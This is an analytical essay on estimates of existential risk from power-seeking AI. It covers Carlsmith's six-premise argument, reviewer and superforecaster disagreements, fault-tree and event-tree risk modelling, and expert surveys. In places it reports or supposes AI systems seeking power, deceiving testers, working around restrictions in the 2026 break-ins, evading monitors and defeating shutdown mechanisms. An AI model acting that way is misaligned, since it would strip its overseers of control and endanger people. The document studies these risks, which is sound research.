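Much of the debate over such estimates concerns one by Carlsmith (2021) in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will gain power that nobody meant them to have and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone.

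### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people.

The table gives his credence, or degree of belief, in each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows what the final answer would be if that premise were certain and the other credences stayed the same.

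| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far | Final answer if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 8% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 6% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 13% |
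| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 8% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 13% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |

Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability below one half, partly because developers can limit a system's abilities and the situations it encounters, as well as control its goals. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless systems actively deceived their testers. He gave premise 4 a higher probability because, if premise 3 is true, some of the many companies and governments with access to such systems will probably take the risk. He was less confident in premise 5 than in premise 4 because a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times that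 of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control.

The product of the six credences is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not change the six credences in the report, so the calculations here use the originals.

### Some systems, in aggregate

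An APS system meets the standard in premise 3 only if it avoids unintended power-seeking on every input it actually encounters. A system that behaves well in a million situations and seeks power in the next one fails. None of the other premises is about the average system either.

Premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and it counts their damage collectively. If companies deploy a million APS systems and 1,000 of them each do $1 billion of damage, the total reaches $1 trillion even if the other 999,000 are harmless. A single system that did all the damage would satisfy the premise too. Premise 5 also adds up power across systems, so it can be true even if no single AI ever rules the world.

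The argument therefore covers catastrophes caused by a single rogue system, by many systems failing together, or by small gains that accumulate, as long as the systems are seeking power. Evidence like Hanson's, that agents usually serve their principals tolerably well, does not contradict any of the six premises, but it could justify a lower credence in premise 4, since systems that rarely betray anyone are less likely to do a combined trillion dollars of damage.

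The argument leaves out both misuse and misalignment that doesn't involve power-seeking. It therefore excludes most of the first half of Christiano's scenario, in which systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want.

### What happens when a premise is certain

Carlsmith's 5% estimate requires at least one principal-agent failure. If no deployed system ever sought power in a way its principals didn't intend, premise 4 would be false and the product would be zero. But making premise 4 certain would add only three percentage points, because Carlsmith already thought it likely given the first three premises.

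His figures imply a 14% chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 in the way he describes. If they do, the chance that the damage ends in existential catastrophe is 40% × 95%, or 38%. His figures therefore make it more likely than not that people would recover from a principal-agent failure of this size.

Premise 4 also requires much more than the failure of at least one system. The incidents of 2026 made that weaker claim certain for unintended acts, but they did perhaps a millionth or less of the damage that premise 4 requires. They should therefore change the 65% estimate only a little.

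The last column of the table mostly reflects which credences were low to begin with, so it can't show where effort would do the most good. Making premise 5 certain raises the total to 13%, but that doesn't mean stopping a disaster from spreading matters more than preventing it, because halving the credence in any premise halves the total.

Treating premises 3 and 4 as certain raises the total to 20%. That would be Carlsmith's estimate if alignment turned out to be hard and the trillion-dollar disaster happened, but his confidence that people could recover stayed the same. His confidence would probably change, because he would learn something from the disaster about how well people can respond.

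The disaster could lower or raise the total. Suppose it comes early, from systems too weak to go further, and governments respond with strict controls. If premise 4 is certain but premise 5 falls from 40% to 10%, the total is 2%, lower than before the disaster. If the disaster instead shows that nobody can stop these systems, and premise 5 rises to 70%, the total is 14%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

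Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probability estimates and published twelve of the reviews. Their overall figures ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The median was just under 3%, but the mean was about 17% because a few reviewers gave very high estimates.

In May 2023, 21 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, answered nearly the same questions. Their medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, and their overall estimate was 1%. They thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely.

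The next table divides several of these forecasts at the trillion-dollar disaster.

| Forecaster | Chance of the disaster (premises 1–4) | Chance that it becomes an existential catastrophe | Product of all six | Overall estimate given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 14% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| A reviewer who expected APS systems by about 2030 | 47% | 93% | 44% | 65% |
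| The reviewer with the lowest estimate | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters almost agreed on how likely the disaster was, but his figure for what would follow was 19 times theirs. Part of that gap comes from premise 6, which concerns what would count as a catastrophe, but most of it comes from whether people would lose power permanently. The comparison is rough because multiplying the medians for each premise does not give the median of the forecasters' individual products. The superforecasters' own overall estimate was about five times the product of their medians.

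The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who put premise 3 at 0.1%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as power, because those means help with almost any goal. Thorstad concludes that neither the usual informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this strong version.

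If he is right, Carlsmith's 40% has less support than it seems to. But a credence of one in a thousand requires something closer to showing that the conclusion is nearly impossible, not just that an argument for it fails. Premise 3 could also be true for a reason mostly unrelated to the thesis, for example if training directly rewarded systems for acquiring resources.

### What events have settled

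Events up to late 2026 have largely settled the first two premises. AI systems now outperform the best humans at some research and hacking tasks, and the models behind the break-ins made and carried out plans over many steps. The third property, strategic awareness, is harder to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a related condition in its version of the argument, that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Current models often suspect that they are in a test, which meets at least part of that condition. As for incentives, companies are competing to sell AI agents and keep making them more capable.

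If premises 1 and 2 are certain and the other credences keep their 2021 values, Carlsmith's overall estimate rises to 10%. The twelve reviewers' median estimate rises from just under 3% to about 10% if only premise 1 is certain. Several reviewers gave low estimates partly because they expected such AI to arrive late or not at all by 2070.

The other credences should change, though. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 allowed for 50 years in which researchers might make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time, which is a reason to raise the 40%.

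The direct evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Anthropic did not foresee the break-ins, so a company can find a system attractive to deploy without knowing how it will behave. But Anthropic's newer models did much better in sandbox tests, and the break-ins revealed no lasting hidden goal. Premise 4 remains open because no incident has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. Nobody can test premise 5 safely, and premise 6 is largely a question about what makes the future valuable. One reviewer gave premise 6 a probability of only 50%, because AI systems that escaped correction might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones.

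### Long chains and low answers

The highest of the twelve estimates came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he objected to the method as well as the numbers. He argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%, so an argument with *n* steps yields a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, a range that includes Carlsmith's 5%.

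The mistake is to estimate the probability of a late step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In a simple example, there is an even chance that the world handles AI badly. If it does, each of six steps towards catastrophe independently has an 80% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each step considered alone therefore has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct probability that all six happen is 13%, because the steps are linked by how well the world handles AI. Anyone who learned that the first five had happened could be almost sure that the world was handling AI badly, and should give the sixth a probability of about 80%.

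Soares illustrates the mistake with the forecaster Nate Silver, who used such a chain to argue that Donald Trump was unlikely to win his party's nomination. Carlsmith agreed that a good argument should make explicit whatever links the steps. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, a forecaster should consider that skill directly.

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and tried a version with three premises: that APS systems become feasible (65%), that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy (35%), and that the misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This agreement supports the estimate less than it seems to, because he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions.

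Soares tried the same comparison on himself. His three-premise total was 77%, and his quick answers to the six premises gave 69%. So the number of steps affects the answer, even for someone on guard against it. But his six-premise total was still more than 13 times Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement must come from their views about AI and about how competently people will respond.

Soares also proposed reversing the chain, so that survival is the outcome that needs everything to go right. In his illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment turns out to be fairly easy (75%), and researchers are competent and care about alignment (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. These weren't his own estimates, but they show how the same habit of assigning cautious probabilities can produce an alarming answer.

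Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three conditions. If they had a 30% chance of surviving whenever at least one condition failed, their overall chance of survival would be 46%. Both chains assume that every step is necessary, and Carlsmith has the better case for most of his steps. It is hard to see how AI systems could permanently take power from humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage, but fairly easy to imagine humanity surviving with only 15 years to prepare.

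Another reviewer thought the chain would lead readers to consider whether a particular system might disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody deploys such a system. Optimism about the second question is harder to justify when there are many developers, and credences close to 100% may be appropriate even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith's premise 4 allows for many developers because it is about "some" systems, but readers who picture one system while judging it will put the credence too low.

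### Missing routes and false exactness

A chain also underestimates the probability if the outcome can happen without some of its steps. Carlsmith says his estimates are lower bounds for this reason. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Systems that don't meet his definition of APS might also seek power.

Such routes can matter a lot. The reviewer who expected APS systems by about 2030 gave credences that multiply to 44%, but an overall estimate of 65%. Carlsmith, however, thought most of the probability went through his six premises. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* lists power-seeking as one of five misaligned motives. The others are curiosity beyond what people have authorised, self-preservation, bias in favour of AI, and seeking users' approval at the expense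 of the truth. Some of these could lead to power-seeking, but a system that told everyone what they wanted to hear might do great harm without seeking power.

Carlsmith also gave two reasons his estimate might be too high. The scenario seemed very specific to him, and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both, but said this was difficult.

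The estimate is also far less precise than a figure like 5.1% suggests. Raising every credence by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives a product of 13%, and lowering every credence by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could confidently say that their credence in premise 3 should be 40% rather than 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

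Carlsmith gave numbers anyway because readers would have to guess what he meant by a phrase like "significant risk". A verbal grade, such as the "weakly plausible" that Uuk and colleagues gave to loss of control, has the same drawback. The six credences let readers find the premise on which they disagree with him, and they made the comparison with the superforecasters possible.

### Risk assessment from nuclear engineering

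Engineers were multiplying conditional probabilities long before anyone applied the method to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That study was the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

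A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to its causes. If the disaster is an AI agent taking over its developer's computers, one route might require an unintended goal, access to the right accounts and a monitor that misses the attack. All three must happen, so their conditional probabilities multiply, as in Carlsmith's chain. But a fault tree can also show alternative routes, which makes them harder to overlook. If one route has a 5% chance and a second, independent route has a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or 7.9%.

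An event tree starts from a first failure and follows what happens next. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an agent tries to escape, a 10% chance that the monitor misses the attempt, and a 10% chance that the shutdown mechanism then fails. The chance that the agent escapes is then 1 in 10,000 each year. If the shutdown mechanism always fails when the monitor does, because both run on a system that the agent has compromised, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000.

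In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that the method is hard to apply to AI systems. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

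Their framework asks assessors to place each risk in a broad band, often spanning a factor of ten, rather than give it an exact probability. Carlsmith's estimate might then appear as "1% to 10%", a range that suits an estimate that varied with his mood. Assessors trace paths forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the harms that might result. They also take one feature at a time, such as a system's skill at planning, and ask what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed fixed. This resembles treating one of Carlsmith's premises as certain, but its purpose is to find new paths to harm.

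The framework separates harms from incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from harms from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms from competence to be larger and harder to test for. They favour broad coverage over detail, even if that means giving "a mediocre answer to the right question".

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports the framework's suggested formula for likelihood, which multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do. For a principal-agent failure, the second factor would have to become the chance that at least one agent uses the capability against its principals' intentions, which depends on how many agents there are and how correlated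 their failures are.

Murray and colleagues' own method multiplies how often a harmful chain of events begins by how likely it is to run to the end and how much harm it then does. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws many random combinations of values from these ranges and shows the spread of the totals. Carlsmith tried something similar with his six premises, which narrowed the range of 1% to 40% somewhat, but he noted that it missed some of the correlations between premises.

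Correlations remain a problem in the newer work. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk treat their quantities as independent, usually without justification. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Estimating every correlation would add more guesses. Some of the experts doubted that extra detail was worth adding while the data are so poor, because it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

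The experts who supply the numbers also have biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence about AI agents, but such events could also lead experts to overestimate the risk of another.

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, the way insurers check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues think researchers should instead build several models on different assumptions and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the risk but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, and that would be enough for many decisions. But a company deciding whether a system is safe to release needs an upper bound on the risk, and models that cover only some of the possible scenarios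 tend to give lower bounds.

These methods have not yet produced a reliable figure for principal-agent failures. Murray and colleagues have tested theirs mainly on cyberattacks by people who use AI, which are misuse rather than principal-agent failures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps paths to loss of control, and treats sudden and gradual loss as separate risks, but does not assign probabilities to the paths. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no equivalent of the standard catalogue of attackers' steps that computer security specialists share. Without one, two research groups could arrive at the same total even if each left out the path that the other considers most dangerous.

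## Expert estimates and the case against relying on them

Most published figures for the risk from AI come from asking experts for a probability, rather than from fault trees or chains of premises. What a figure means depends on the event the experts were asked about. Extinction caused by AI includes a plague that terrorists engineer with an AI model's help, while extinction because people fail to control AI does not. The second event is much closer to principal-agent failure, but people often quote estimates for both as if they were estimates of the same thing.

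### What researchers answered in 2023

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, about 15% of those invited. Nearly all of them estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but each saw only one of three versions of the question.

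| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The two versions about AI advances cover AI risk as a whole, including misuse. The version about control is close to principal-agent failure, but it covers only the most extreme cases. An agent that killed a million people would count only if humanity never recovered.

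Another question in the survey resembles the at-least-one question. About 660 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. This is not an estimate of principal-agent failure either, since a system might gain power because its owner told it to. Respondents were more confident that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which 82% thought likely or very likely. Claude models were already doing this in 2026 when they worked around restrictions.

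A year before the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 169 experts and forecasters to estimate the likelihood of threats to humanity, including AI causing human extinction by 2100. According to Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median, 4.75%, so the superforecasters' median was lower. The extinction question also counted extinction caused by misuse of AI, but it excluded futures in which people survive without power. Carlsmith's scenario, which superforecasters put at 1%, includes those futures.

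### A narrower event with a higher median

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate was 10% for extinction through loss of control and 5% for extinction from AI advances of any kind. Both medians were the same as in 2022, when far fewer people answered.

Nobody saw both versions, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. But if the same people had answered both consistently, they could not have produced these medians. At least half would have put the broader event at 5% or less, and therefore the narrower event at 5% or less too, so the narrower event's median could not have been 10%.

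Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the answers. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the doubled median exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 51.4% for the version about control and above 41% for the other two.

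Naming a particular cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine and led to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. The wording could also have misled people. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 10% chance of extinction if they can't. She should answer 5%, but she will answer 10% if she thinks the question assumes that people can't control AI.

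The survey can't be used to divide the risk between principal-agent failure and everything else, because subtracting one median from the other would give misuse and all other causes a probability of minus 5%. Katja Grace, who led the survey, draws a more modest conclusion in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says the median researcher gives at least a 5% probability to AI causing extinction or something similar, and all three versions support this.

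### Estimates in 2026

In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race towards systems that might be impossible to control. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, posted in support of him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade".

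Hubinger's figure is further from the 2023 median than it looks. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% in ten years would become 65% in a hundred, while the researchers' median for a hundred years was 5%, even though their question also included disempowerment. The risk may not be constant, because most of it might fall in the few years when AI first becomes far more capable than people. Hubinger's wording also doesn't exclude people using AI to kill everyone, so his figure covers AI risk as a whole.

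The same is true of an estimate by Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* that he gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called this "ridiculously high". The table gives other estimates that Axios and Shendruk collected. People in the field call such a figure their p(doom).

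| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Above 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Above 80% |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Above 0% |
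| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | "A lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Amodei's estimate is for a catastrophic outcome, which most people might survive. Few of the estimates come with a date.

People at MIRI are far more worried than most, mainly about principal-agent failure. Nate Soares's estimate of more than 77% was for Carlsmith's scenario, which excludes misuse. He and Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes a conditional claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligent AI. A reader who fully accepted that claim, but thought there was only a 30% chance that anyone would build such a system this century, should put the overall risk for the century at 30%.

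Christiano has also stated his expectations conditionally. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, and said he shared the fear that AI could enter a rapid cycle of improving itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a warning from him that applies "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". The warning concerns principal-agent failure, but we can't compare it with Hubinger's 10% without knowing how likely Christiano thinks the condition is.

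Axios published expert estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. Cyberattacks and weapons, a category that consists largely of misuse, followed at 21%. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three of those five points to AI, again without separating misuse from loss of control.

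*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. We also can't infer researchers' risk estimates from whether they favour slowing down. One researcher might favour it because of a 2% risk, while another might oppose it despite a 20% risk because he expects rivals to carry on.

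The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. These opinions concern principal-agent failure more than AI risk as a whole, but they are not estimates of extinction risk. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), pointed out that losing control need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

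### The case against the numbers

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Estimates of the chance of dying in a plane crash draw on more than a century of aviation records, and forecasts of tomorrow's rain draw on physics and a long history of measurements. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases to count. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom she quotes, argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Hinton described his own figure as a "wild guess".

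A good theory could make up for the missing cases. Engineers, for example, can use theory to estimate the load at which a new bridge would fall. But Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about what is likely to happen once AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones.

Forecasters can earn trust by being right often, but predicting extinction gives them little chance to do so. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after an extinction, and survival is only weak evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%, and an observer trusts them equally. If humanity survives the ten years, the observer should trust the second forecaster only a little more, at 52% to 48%.

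Forecasters have a mixed record on easier questions. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to reach an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. Other forecasters have done better over short periods. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research, according to Epoch AI. Three quarters of the respondents also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their success is a reason to listen to them about next year's benchmarks, but extremely bad outcomes also depend on things that benchmark scores don't, such as whether governments react in time and whether a rogue system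 can get enough computers.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. If a third of researchers in a field were worried, and they were twice as likely as the rest to respond, half of the respondents would be worried. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

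AI Impacts has a fairly strong answer to the concern about selection bias. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken part because extinction worried them. Some bias surely remains with a response rate of 15%, but enthusiasts alone can't account for the median.

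Estimates were quite different in a strongly self-selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard were asked a similar question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

The form of a question can affect an estimate more than who answers it. In one experiment, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who answered with a percentage. If a respondent who said 5% could have said one in several million when asked differently, the 5% can hardly be treated as a measurement.

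AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers are this easily swayed. It argues that someone who put the risk at one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Both points are reasonable, and the experiment seems to have been done only once. But even the researchers' answers changed a lot with the wording. They expected that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116.

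When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% prioritized existential risk. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks. These results are consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which he is almost sure will happen. The team said in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers were valuable for understanding how researchers perceive risk, not for making predictions.

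### Deciding without a reliable number

Someone still has to decide how much to spend on safety and how fast to build AI. AI Impacts argues that such decisions already depend on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The measure is worth paying for if the risk is above 10%. A government that agrees about the cost and the benefit but refuses to pay is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never mentioned a probability.

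At that price, the difference between 5% and 10% changes the decision, and we can't rely on the survey to distinguish them. If the measure costs $100 million, it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, so nearly everyone who has given a serious estimate would make the same choice. Rough numbers are therefore good enough to justify cheap precautions, but they give much weaker support for expensive ones, such as a long halt to AI development. They give equally weak support for continuing at full speed, which could cost more than a halt.

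The argument shows that a decision implies a probability, but not that the probability should come from a survey. A government might also refuse the measure because it doubts the measure would work. It can sometimes avoid having to settle on one estimate by choosing precautions that help under many of them, such as a reliable way to switch an agent off.

Some researchers instead study decisions that depend on the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what probability of catastrophe a planner who cared about everyone's welfare should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. Conitzer analyses whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 people who work on national security, and 61% thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the threshold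 they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

This question is more useful for making a decision than asking for a probability alone, because the answers also reflect how much risk people will accept. But two people can give the same answer for different reasons, one because he thinks the risk is 30% and the other because she won't accept even 1%. The respondents answered before the break-ins of 2026, and their lead researcher expected that the break-ins would have changed the results.

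### A mathematician outside the field

Just after winning a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up research to work on AI safety. He asked another mathematician, Timothy Gowers, to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

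He admits that he avoided the question for years. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. He had similarly once put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because he had heard that nobody could read it and keep eating meat. Some outsiders who are calm about AI may therefore have avoided the arguments rather than weighed them.

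Gowers thinks of the debate in layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at first on the bottom, the standard replies above them, and the replies to those above that. In January 2025 he discussed the subject with Yudkowsky for three hours, in a recorded conversation that was never published. He mainly argued then that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill people. He now puts his arguments from that time in the bottom layer. He wants people who dismiss the risk to know that their first objections have answers, but he is too uncertain himself to try to persuade readers of any particular level of risk.

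This is a sensible approach for an outsider, because following an argument doesn't require trusting anyone's percentage. But a view can have many layers of replies mainly because its supporters have spent longer writing them. Gowers also organised much of his thinking around the book by Soares and Yudkowsky, who are near one end of the range of opinion.

His one calculation is that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. This has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of the total risk. But the 0.1% is also a guess, and almost any project would look worthwhile if its founders could claim a small effect on the chance of extinction. Work on AI safety could even raise the risk, for example by making developers too confident.

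### Reading the disagreement

Well-informed people give estimates from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so an outsider can infer that the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Anyone who is almost certain either way needs to explain why so many others with the same evidence are wrong. Most researchers aren't certain. In the 2023 survey, 48% of those who thought human-level AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

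The spread also affects which average to use. The median, 5%, is the typical researcher's estimate. An outsider who thought each respondent equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, 16%. A minority with very high estimates raises the mean substantially, so using it makes sense only if that minority is as well informed as the other respondents.

Agreement among many worried experts is also weaker evidence than it seems if they have all learned from one another. Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company and saw many of the same results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately. Similarly, nine AI judges that make the same mistakes provide only about as much evidence as two independent judges. The same is true of sceptics who have all read the same rebuttal.

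In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments while those who find the subject implausible don't. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that the worried experts are right.

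Field also found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. An outsider can examine that difference directly. The break-ins of 2026 count against the idea that AI systems are only tools, because the models chose actions nobody had asked for. But a researcher can accept this and still expect developers to contain such systems, and the two camps would then disagree about how well containment works.
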